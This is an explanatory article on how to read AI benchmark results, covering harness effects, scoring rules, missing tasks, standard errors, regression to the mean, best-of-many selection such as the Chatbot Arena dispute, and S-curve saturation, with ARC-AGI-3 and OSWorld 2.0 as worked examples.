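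Which harness to use depends on the question. Readers who want to know what AI systems can do today should look at the best result with tools people can actually use. To tell whether models have improved, they should compare results from the same harness on both dates, and preferably repeat the comparison in a second harness.

Astra passes that test. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. With reasoning kept and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder semi-private ones. The harness explains the difference between Astra's own scores of 99.9% and 62.7%, but not why Astra did so much better than its predecessor in both setups.

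### Partial credit and full completion

The scoring rule can produce an apparent jump as well. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder successor to the OSWorld benchmark, with 108 long computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One of them is to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which allows two different scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tested its own system on the benchmark, gives the formulas:

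partial score = 100 × (sum of the task scores) / (number of tasks)

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / (number of tasks)

Each task score lies between 0 and 1. If an agent passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task, its partial score would be 96% and its full-completion score would be zero.

In the benchmark's original tests, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% in the same runs. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra. Based on the two partial scores, AI closed 39% of the gap to a perfect score in about three months. Comparing Astra's partial score with Opus 4.8's full-completion rate would inflate that figure to 65%.

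That comparison still mixes different versions of the test. OpenAI used the August release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, which *RSIAgent* puts at 82 of the 108. The best like-for-like figures are in OpenAI's table, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same release, task subset and partial measure. Astra's score closes 20% of the gap left by GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% of the gap left by Opus 5.

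The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks (18.2% against 13.0%). A small change in the setup, letting Opus 4.7 make several tool calls per step instead of one, raised its full-completion score from 13.9% to 18.2% but barely changed its partial score.

Partial credit and full completion are both valid measures. Partial credit shows progress that an all-or-nothing score misses, which is useful when most attempts fail near the end. Full completion is more relevant to someone who needs the expense claim filed, though a nearly finished claim may still save them some work.

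### How to bound a score when tasks are missing

Sometimes a model doesn't have a valid score on every task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on partial credit in Agents' Last Exam. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in for Fable.

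Those nine tasks could have been easier or harder than the rest, and there is no need to guess. The true average on all 122 must lie between two extremes, one where Fable scores zero on every missing task and one where it scores 100%:

lowest possible score = (scored tasks × average score) / all tasks

highest possible score = (scored tasks × average score + missing tasks × 100) / all tasks

IBTimes UK reports the leads but not the scores. It puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.3% in OpenAI's September table. If both figures refer to the same measurement, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable about 59.0%. Fable's score on all 122 tasks would then be at least (113 × 59.0) / 122, or 54.6%, which assumes it scored zero on the nine tasks left out. If it scored 100% on those nine, its score would be (113 × 59.0 + 9 × 100) / 122, or 62.0%.

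So GPT-6.2 Astra stays ahead even if Fable would have done all nine missing tasks perfectly. This order doesn't depend much on the assumed scores. With a lead of 5.5 points, it holds as long as Fable scored above about 25%. The size of the lead is less certain and could be anywhere from 2.5 to 9.9 points. GPT-6.2 Astra closed between 7% and 22% of the gap between Fable's score and 100%.

The bounds account only for the missing tasks, not for the models' different effort settings, which were "xhigh" for Astra and the maximum for Fable. A better solution would be to calculate Astra's average on the same 113 tasks. This would require its score on each task but no new test runs.

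When many tasks are missing, the bounds are too wide to be much use. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra's partial score on all 108 tasks could be anywhere from 55% to 79%, even if we ignore the changes between releases. The lower end is almost the same as Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Astra would score that low only if it earned no credit on any of the 26 missing tasks, which is very unlikely, but its published score can't rule it out.

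### When two scores are like for like

A like-for-like comparison of scores needs the same tasks, from the same release of the benchmark, and the same scoring rule and harness. Testers should also choose the reasoning effort in the same way for each score, so that they don't compare the best of several settings with a single run. They should treat missing and failed runs the same way for each score too.

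Two scores on the same benchmark aren't comparable if the test setups differ too much. Like the original study, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the June release of OSWorld 2.0 and all 108 tasks. But its agent could run commands directly on the computer as well as use the mouse and keyboard. It also used a different model to grade some answers and to play the user whom an agent can ask for information. Grading by a model accounts for 11.5% of the total score on OSWorld 2.0, so changing the grader could move a partial score by at most about 11.5 points. The effects of the extra commands and the different simulated user have no such limit.

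Epoch AI's review of testing practice helps show which differences in setup matter most. Changing the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA Diamond, a science quiz with 198 questions, gave scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Developers have also reported large effects from the interface used to reach a model. MiniMax found a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

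Technical failures can look like a lack of ability. OpenAI once ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. Depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved, its score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range. In Epoch's tests, some companies that host open models cut answers short or refused requests that came too fast. Epoch counted each request that still failed after several retries as a wrong answer, which substantially lowered those hosts' scores. It used this rule only to compare hosts, and normally makes sure such errors are gone before publishing a score.

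Even runs with the same listed settings can differ in practice. Epoch ran GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort through a service that passes requests on to various hosts, and one host, Amazon Bedrock, never received the setting. The model performed the same at all three levels, so anyone who trusted the labels would have concluded that extra reasoning made no difference.

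## Chance, selection and regression to the mean

Two tests of the same model can give different scores even with the same harness, settings and scoring rule. Every score reflects some luck, and the scores that attract attention tend to reflect more good luck than most.

The English scientist Francis Galton described the pattern behind this in 1886, after comparing the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents. Very tall parents had tall children, but on average the children were only about two-thirds as far above average height as their parents. Very tall children also had parents who were, on average, closer to average height, so heights were not becoming more uniform from one generation to the next. Exceptional height usually comes partly from causes that a person's parents and children don't share.

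When a result is picked out for being extreme, the next measurement tends to be less extreme. This is called regression to the mean. A model with a record score is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. On a new set of tasks it is just as able but unlikely to be as lucky, so its score tends to be lower.

### How far chance can move a score

A model's true score is the average it would get over endless reruns on endless tasks of the same kind. Nobody can observe it, so a reported score has to serve as an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. This makes it possible to calculate the standard error, which is the typical distance between the reported score and the true score that chance alone produces. If each task is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

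standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of tasks)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a human baseline of 64%, and the frontier score rises from 40% to 52% in a month. AI has gained 12 of the 24 points it lacked, so it has closed half the gap. The standard error is 4.9 points for the old score and 5.0 for the new one. Both scores contain luck, so the error of the difference is larger than either:

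standard error of the difference = √(4.9² + 5.0²) = 7.0 points

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gain. Here it runs from about −2 to 26 points, so the data alone can't rule out that the new model is slightly worse than the old one.

### How much of a jump to believe

We can do better than that interval if we know roughly how fast true scores on the benchmark tend to rise. A 12-point gain is more believable if such gains are common than if most months bring two or three points. The standard way to combine the two kinds of information is to shrink the measured gain toward the usual one:

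expected true gain = m + r × (observed gain − m)

r = variance of true gains / (variance of true gains + error variance)

Here m is the usual monthly gain, and each variance is the square of the corresponding spread or standard error. The factor r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the surprise that we should keep, like Galton's two-thirds. If the benchmark had no error, r would be 1 and we could accept the measured gain in full. As the error grows, r falls toward 0, where we would learn almost nothing from the new score.

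If true monthly gains average 3 points with a standard deviation of 4, then r = 16 / (16 + 49), or 0.25, and the expected true gain is 3 + 0.25 × (12 − 3), or 5.2 points. That is 22% of the gap rather than half. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, r would be 0.77, and the expected true gain would be 9.9 points, or 41% of the gap. The true gain we should infer from the same two scores therefore depends heavily on the size of the benchmark.

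The 5.2-point gain is only an average. The true gain in such cases would vary around it with a spread of about 3.5 points, so a true gain of 10 points wouldn't be very surprising.

The result also depends on what we assume about the usual gains. If their spread were 8 points instead of 4, the expected true gain on 100 tasks would be 8.1 points. The formula also assumes that true gains follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones practically impossible, but AI progress may not work like that. Suppose one month in 20 brings a breakthrough, with an average true gain of 20 points and the same spread of 4, and the other months are ordinary. If we then measure a gain of 22 points on 100 tasks, there is about a 45% chance that it was a breakthrough month, and the expected true gain is over 13 points. The formula, which ignores breakthroughs, gives less than 8. Someone who applies it mechanically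 to a field with occasional breakthroughs will dismiss some of them as luck.

### Paired comparisons, repeated runs and related tasks

The standard error of 7 points treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. If both models took the same 100 tasks, we can compare them task by task. Suppose both models solve 33 of the tasks, only the new one solves 19, only the old one solves 7, and neither solves the remaining 41. The scores are still 52% and 40%, but the tasks on which the models agree tell us nothing about which is better, and much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Miller gives the formula:

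paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

The correlation measures how far the same tasks are easy or hard for both models. In this example it is 0.5, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 7 to about 5 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Wang (2025) with showing that paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones. Paired comparisons require each model's result on every task, but companies usually publish only the totals.

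A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging several attempts reduces this source of luck, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Miller gives an example where task difficulty is evenly spread from impossible to trivial. Averaging four runs of each task halves the error variance compared with a single run, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

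Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results differ between repeated runs of the same setup. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The best and worst runs of the same combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The variation remained even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory always give the same answer. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small differences then grew into different strategies.

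One of these agents averaged 31.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The formula for right-or-wrong tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the same score. The standard deviation is smaller because all ten runs used the same 500 problems, so it reflects only the variation in the agent's attempts. Someone who wants to know how the agent would do on new problems needs the standard error.

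Small gains take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues showing that it takes about nine runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

An agent's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

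When tasks are related, the standard error is larger than the simple formula gives. MGSM, one of Miller's examples, has 2,500 maths questions, but these are 250 problems in several languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in French too, so the 2,500 questions contain much less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Taking this into account raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, the standard error tripled.

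The table applies these corrections one at a time to the 12-point gain, still taking the usual gain to be 3 points, with a spread of 4.

| Test | Standard error of the difference | Expected true gain | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate tasks, one run | 7.0 | 5.2 | 22% |
| Same 100 tasks for both models, paired | 5.0 | 6.6 | 27% |
| 100 tasks, four runs each, unpaired | 5.0 | 6.6 | 27% |
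| 20 groups of five tasks that stand or fall together | 15.7 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 1,000 separate tasks, one run | 2.2 | 9.9 | 41% |

Published standard errors may also be too small. The paper on behaviour changes cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too low. If the real standard error in the example were 14 points instead of 7, the expected true gain would fall to 3.7 points, barely more than in an ordinary month.

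### Reporting the best of many results

The selection discussed so far arises because people notice large jumps. Developers can add to the bias by running several tests and publishing the best result. If ten variants of a model are equally good and the developer reports the highest score, it will be 1.5 standard errors too high on average. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and scores around 50%, that is nearly 8 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.6 standard errors for two to 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

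These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent. If all ten variants take the same tasks, they share any luck in the choice of tasks, so picking the best one benefits only from luck in their answers. With task difficulty spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the bias would be about 6 points instead of 8. It is smaller on a larger benchmark. In two of the setups Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best of ten runs beat the average by 1.0 and 2.5 points.

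A developer can also pick the best attempt at each task. One agent in the same study solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Agents That Matter* that gains from retrying are easily mistaken for better design. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they had a model try again up to five times whenever its code failed the example tests, and raised the temperature a little each time. This did about as well as the most elaborate agents they compared it with. Retrying is fair if users can also check the answers, as programmers often can. But comparing one model's best of five attempts with another's single attempt gives little evidence about which model is better.

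Selection also happens without developers' involvement, as when a journalist reports each month on whichever benchmark moved most. Suppose 20 benchmarks each have a standard error of 7 points for a month's change, and no model actually improves. The largest of the 20 changes will still average about 13 points, more than the jump in the example, so the journalist will have an apparent jump to report every month.

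Selection can make a gain look smaller, too. The old record was also the highest of several scores, so luck probably raised it. If two companies each report the best of ten variants, much of the bias cancels out when their scores are compared. The comparison is most biased when only one company does this.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of such selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns millions of these votes into ratings.

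*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many variants on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. According to the paper, only a few companies seemed to know that they could do this. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The abstract of the conference version adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

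To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a developer who tests more and more variants with an average rating of 1200 and keeps the best. The paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a boost of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The researchers also tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

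Arena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected much of this. It argued that the simulation didn't use real data and that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily, which determined the result. In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 variants raised the best rating by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. On its scale, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning roughly 52% of head-to-head votes. Arena also pointed out that the bias fades as new votes come in after a model's release. It said the ratings of the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B were within the margin of error of each other.

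Arena is right about the copies, because their published margins imply a standard error of roughly 10 points each, which makes a 17-point difference only slightly larger than expected by chance. But the same margins suggest that the bias can exceed 11 points. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which requires more votes or more informative ones.

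Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, further objects that the simulation mixes luck with real improvement, since variants of a model can differ in true score and finding the best one is part of what a benchmark is for. In the researchers' second experiment, two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone how much of the 38-point difference was luck. If the higher-scoring variant really was better, publishing it was not a distortion, though a competitor who could test only one variant would still have been at a disadvantage.

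Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Picking the best of several noisy scores always inflates the result on average, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the effect. With thousands of votes, Arena's estimate seems closer to the truth than a boost of 100 points. Arena says the boost fades, but that happens too late for the launch-day headline. Arena had previously published a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so the votes that helped a company choose its variant also counted toward the published score. In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Its *Leaderboard Policy*, published under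 the organisation's other name, LMArena, goes further and treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until there are enough fresh votes.

### Epoch's check of self-reported scores

If companies routinely published lucky scores, independent testers should get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this by comparing eight models' published scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science quiz, with its own results. The largest difference in a company's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta published 69.8% and Epoch measured 67.0%. GPT-5's published score was 85.7%, and Epoch's was 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

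The check is good evidence against large inflation in scores, but it could easily miss a small amount. Epoch's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a single model's published score would have had to be at least 4 points too high to stand out. Those errors also include luck in the choice of questions, which hardly matters when both scores come from the same questions, so the check is more lenient than it needs to be.

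Across all the models, the published scores averaged 0.7 points higher than Epoch's. The published score for Mistral Large came from an outside tester and was lower than Epoch's. The seven scores that companies reported themselves averaged 1.1 points higher, and six of the seven were above Epoch's. That could be chance or a small selection effect. Either way, the difference is far too small to produce a 12-point jump, at least on a well-known quiz that anyone can rerun.

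### Lower retests and slower months

Regression to the mean can affect either a model's score or the pace of progress, and the two are easy to confuse.

When a score regresses, the same model does worse on a retest. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes an extreme example from a single task about reimbursing expenses. Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while Google's Gemini scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. Anyone who had picked the best performer and ruled out Gemini after the first run would have been surprised by the third. ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which looks like a lack of ability rather than bad luck.

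In the 100-task example, the expected true gain was 5.2 points, so about 6.8 of the 12 points were luck. Some of this was good luck for the new model, and some was bad luck for the old one. If we knew nothing else about either model and retested both on 100 fresh tasks, the new model would score about 49% on average instead of 52%, and the old one about 43% instead of 40%.

The pace of progress can regress to the mean even when scores are measured perfectly. Suppose true gains average 3 points a month with a spread of 4, and each month's gain is independent of the others. On average, the best of 12 months will bring a gain of 9.5 points, and the month after it will bring 3. The 9.5 points are real and aren't lost, but progress has returned to its usual pace. This slowdown needs no explanation such as a lack of data or money.

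However, monthly gains may not be independent, because a new training method could help several models in a row. If half of a month's excess over the usual gain carried over to the next month, a gain of 9.5 points would be followed by one of 6.3 on average. That is slower, but still well above the usual pace.

With noisy scores, both effects can occur at once. In the example, the record-holder scored 52% but had a true score of about 49%. If the next month's model is better by the usual 3 points, it will score about 52% on fresh tasks. Readers would see a large jump one month and no progress the next, although true scores rose by about 5 points and then by 3.

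Regression to the mean implies that the next model will be better by roughly the usual amount, though its measured score may not show this. It doesn't apply to a different, weaker model. ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, but that score isn't evidence of whether the record scores of July and September were lucky.

### Could luck explain the ARC-AGI-3 jumps?

Each of the 55 semi-private games in *ARC-AGI-3* contributes a score between 0 and 100%. For any given average, the scores vary most when every game scores either 0 or 100%, so the formula for right-or-wrong tasks gives roughly the largest standard error that 55 independent games could produce. Levels of the same game share its rules, so counting them as separate tasks would understate the standard error.

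| Step | Gain in points | Largest standard error of the difference | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 (July) | 22.4 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra (September) | 32.5 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 54.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

If there were no true difference, a gain of 3.1 standard errors would occur by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons, and a gain of 3.6 about once in 6,000. These odds are approximate, because the bell curve fits poorly when one of the scores is close to zero. They are also conservative, because models probably find some of the same games easy. If the correlation between their results were 0.3, the two gains would be 3.6 and 4.3 standard errors.

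ARC-AGI-3 attracted attention because its scores jumped, so we should allow for selection. If someone watched 20 benchmarks on which nothing improved, the chance of at least one jump as large as July's would be about 2%. Selection can't plausibly account for the whole rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, because even the highest of a million random draws would typically be only about 5 standard errors above the average.

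Shrinkage requires an estimate of the usual gain, which is hard to get here. If we used only the spring, when the record barely rose, we would attribute nearly all of July's gain to luck. The September result shows that this would have been badly wrong. A rough alternative is to use the four increases in the record from March to September, which averaged about 16 points with a spread of about 15. With the largest possible errors from the table, July's expected true gain would then be 21 points instead of 22.4, and September's would be 28 instead of 32.5. Astra would have closed about 40% of the remaining gap, rather than 47%. Four increases are far too few for a precise estimate, and using the September result to judge July relies on hindsight, but luck seems to have exaggerated the jumps only modestly.

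Astra's score was also the best of six effort levels, while ARC Prize ran Opus 5 at only one. If the six levels had been equally good and their scores had differed only by independent chance, picking the best would have inflated Astra's score by at most about 8 points. Subtracting all 8 still leaves Astra 24 points ahead. Most of the differences between the levels were probably real, since the score rose steadily from low effort to maximum.

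The differences between Astra's scores in ARC Prize's second harness look more like luck. The best score, 99.9%, was 1.5 standard deviations above the average of 98.3%, and the best of six equally good variants would typically be 1.3 above by chance. The 99.9% therefore probably slightly overstates Astra's performance, but its difference from the average is less than one game out of 55.

A developer could have tested many private variants on these games, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. ARC Prize discourages this by stating in its testing policy that the evaluations are not meant for improving a model step by step. That makes heavy selection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the foundation doesn't publish how many unreleased variants it has tested.

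None of these calculations can identify the cause of the gains. A jump that came from training on similar games would look just as significant.

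## Why steady improvement can look like a jump, and what saturation does to the score

A gain in score can be real, and far too large to be due to chance, even if progress has not sped up. Scores run from 0 to 100%, and a system that improves at a steady rate usually moves through the middle of that range much faster than through either end.

Suppose a benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. At first, a steadily improving system can solve only the easy tasks, and its score barely moves. Then the medium tasks come within reach, dozens of them in a short time. After that, only the hardest tasks are left, along with any faulty ones, and the score levels off. On a graph, it traces a stretched-out S. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

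score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the system's ability compared with the difficulty of a typical task, and e is about 2.718. At x = 0, the score is 50%. The logit reverses the calculation and turns a score p back into x:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so gaining one logit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The table shows a system that gains one logit every month on a benchmark where humans score 100%.

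| Month | Logit | Score | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | – | – |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 8% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 17% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 32% |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 56% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 60% |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 62% |

The number of points gained each month peaks in the middle and then shrinks, but the share of the remaining gap closed each month keeps growing, toward a limit of 63%. Once this system passes 50%, it closes roughly half the remaining gap or more every month. A headline about AI closing half the gap in a month may therefore describe a system that is improving no faster than before.

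The way people design benchmarks makes scores likely to rise slowly at first. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, because higher scores leave too little room for improvement and the benchmark soon becomes useless. This advice is sensible, but it puts new benchmarks on the flat early part of the curve. If models keep improving, we should expect a few months of little change followed by a sudden rise.

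Real scores don't always follow an S-curve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three kinds of curve to the record scores on five benchmarks. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted best for GPQA Diamond and for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A straight line fitted best for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. For HumanEval, the best fit was a lopsided S-curve with a ceiling of 104%, which no score can reach. Each fit used only seven to ten records, and one shape was clearly better than the others only for GPQA Diamond and MATH. A straight line is also plausible because a benchmark whose tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard would produce one.

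### When every step has to go right

Agents often need to complete many steps in a row, which makes the curve steeper. If one mistake ruins the task and each step is equally risky, then:

chance of success = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)

On a 20-step task, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts. At 95% reliability it succeeds in 36%, and at 98% in 67%. As its average number of mistakes per attempt falls from 2 to 0.4, the agent goes from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

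Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so the formula underestimates their success rate. Learning to repair mistakes can also cause a jump. If an agent errs on 10% of steps and learns to repair half of its errors, it effectively becomes 95% reliable per step. Its success rate triples, even though it still errs on 10% of steps.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule has a similar effect because it squares efficiency. A system that finishes every level but takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1%. Halving the number of actions three times raises the score to 4%, then 16%, then 64%. The relative improvement is the same each time, but the score rises by 3 points, then 12, then 48.

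The extra weight on later levels can also make steady improvement look like a jump. If each new version of a system plays at the baseline pace and gets one level further in every five-level game, its successive scores are 7%, 20%, 40%, 67% and 100%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated this problem since 2022, mostly in terms of model size rather than time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

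In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness often comes from the metric. When a model adds two long numbers, the usual scoring gives credit only if every digit is right, so one mistake fails the whole sum, as it would in a task with many steps. When the researchers measured how far each wrong answer was from the right one, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

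Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the exact answer is often what matters. For example, a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. This doesn't really contradict the 2023 argument, since a model that steadily gets more digits right can suddenly become more useful.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) ranked models by how well they predicted text in training, rather than by size. On some tasks, models scored no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then scores began to rise. This happened even with metrics that give partial credit, so the choice of metric can't explain every case.

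However, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve that can be predicted from weaker models' results. The 2023 argument therefore seems right about many sudden gains, but not all. A finer measure, such as the number of steps completed, can show whether a system was already improving before its score jumped.

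### The ARC-AGI-3 records in logits

Converting the ARC-AGI-3 records to logits changes which step looks unusual.

| Date (2026) | Score | Logit | Rise in logits | Days | Rise per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late March | 0.50% | −5.3 | – | – | – |
| 9 July | 7.78% | −2.5 | 2.8 | 106 | 0.8 |
| 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 | 1.6 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | +0.5 | 1.4 | 41 | 1.0 |

The score gained the most points in September, but in logits it rose only slightly faster than in the spring. In July, it rose about four times as fast as in the spring. The table leaves out Claude Opus 4.8's score of 1.5% from about 1 June. Including it would split the first period into a slow part, at 0.5 logits per 30 days, and a faster one, at 1.4.

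These figures are only an illustration. The logistic formula describes the share of tasks that a system solves, whereas ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently it plays compared with people, as *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's result also shows how much the curve depends on the harness. Its system has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The paper reports 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness, though ARC Prize has not verified the higher score.

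Logits also exaggerate tiny differences near zero. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring, one logit below Opus 4.6's 0.50%, and the difference between 38% and 62% is also one logit. But the difference between the two models is only 0.32 points, and a model could gain 0.36 by finishing the first two levels of one five-level game at the human pace. If the series started at 0.18%, the spring pace would be 1.1 logits per 30 days, even closer to September's.

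July still stands out, but partly because GPT-5.6 Sol's score was low. If the record had risen by the same number of logits every day from March to September, it would have been about 18% on 9 July, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and about 28% on 24 July, close to Opus 5's 30%. The harness may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low. If it had scored 22%, the rough estimate given earlier for better settings, July's pace would fall to 0.9 logits per 30 days, similar to September's. But that comparison mixes two harnesses, and the steady line necessarily matches the first and last scores because it was calculated from them.

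### Was an earlier model already at 20%?

July's step would also shrink if a stronger model already existed but was missing from the official records. In its report on Opus 5, The Decoder wrote, citing ARC Prize, that Anthropic's "Fable-class" models had reached around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a month before GPT-5.6 Sol. If Fable 5 could already score 20% then, GPT-5.6 Sol would never have held the record, and Opus 5 would have closed 13% of the remaining gap rather than 24%.

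ARC Prize's published results don't confirm the figure. Its page on Opus 5 doesn't include it, and its list of results gives Fable 5's scores on the two older benchmarks but leaves the ARC-AGI-3 column blank. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the private test set.

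If Fable 5's 20% is accurate, it may therefore come from the easier public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was 58% of its public score, and the same ratio would give Fable 5 a semi-private score of about 12%.

With either figure, the jump would still be there, but it would come earlier. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% about a week before Fable 5 came out. A rise from there to 12% is 2.2 logits, and a rise to 20% is 2.8, both larger than July's 1.6. So the order in which models are tested can decide which month appears to have the largest jump. The order matters less over a longer period. From 1.5% in early June to 30% in late July, the record rose by 3.3 logits in under eight weeks, nearly twice the average pace from March to September, whatever Fable 5 scored in between.

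### What makes a benchmark saturated

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, because better models may still score higher. Reaching the human baseline is not enough for saturation, since models can still differ above it.

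They measure saturation with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

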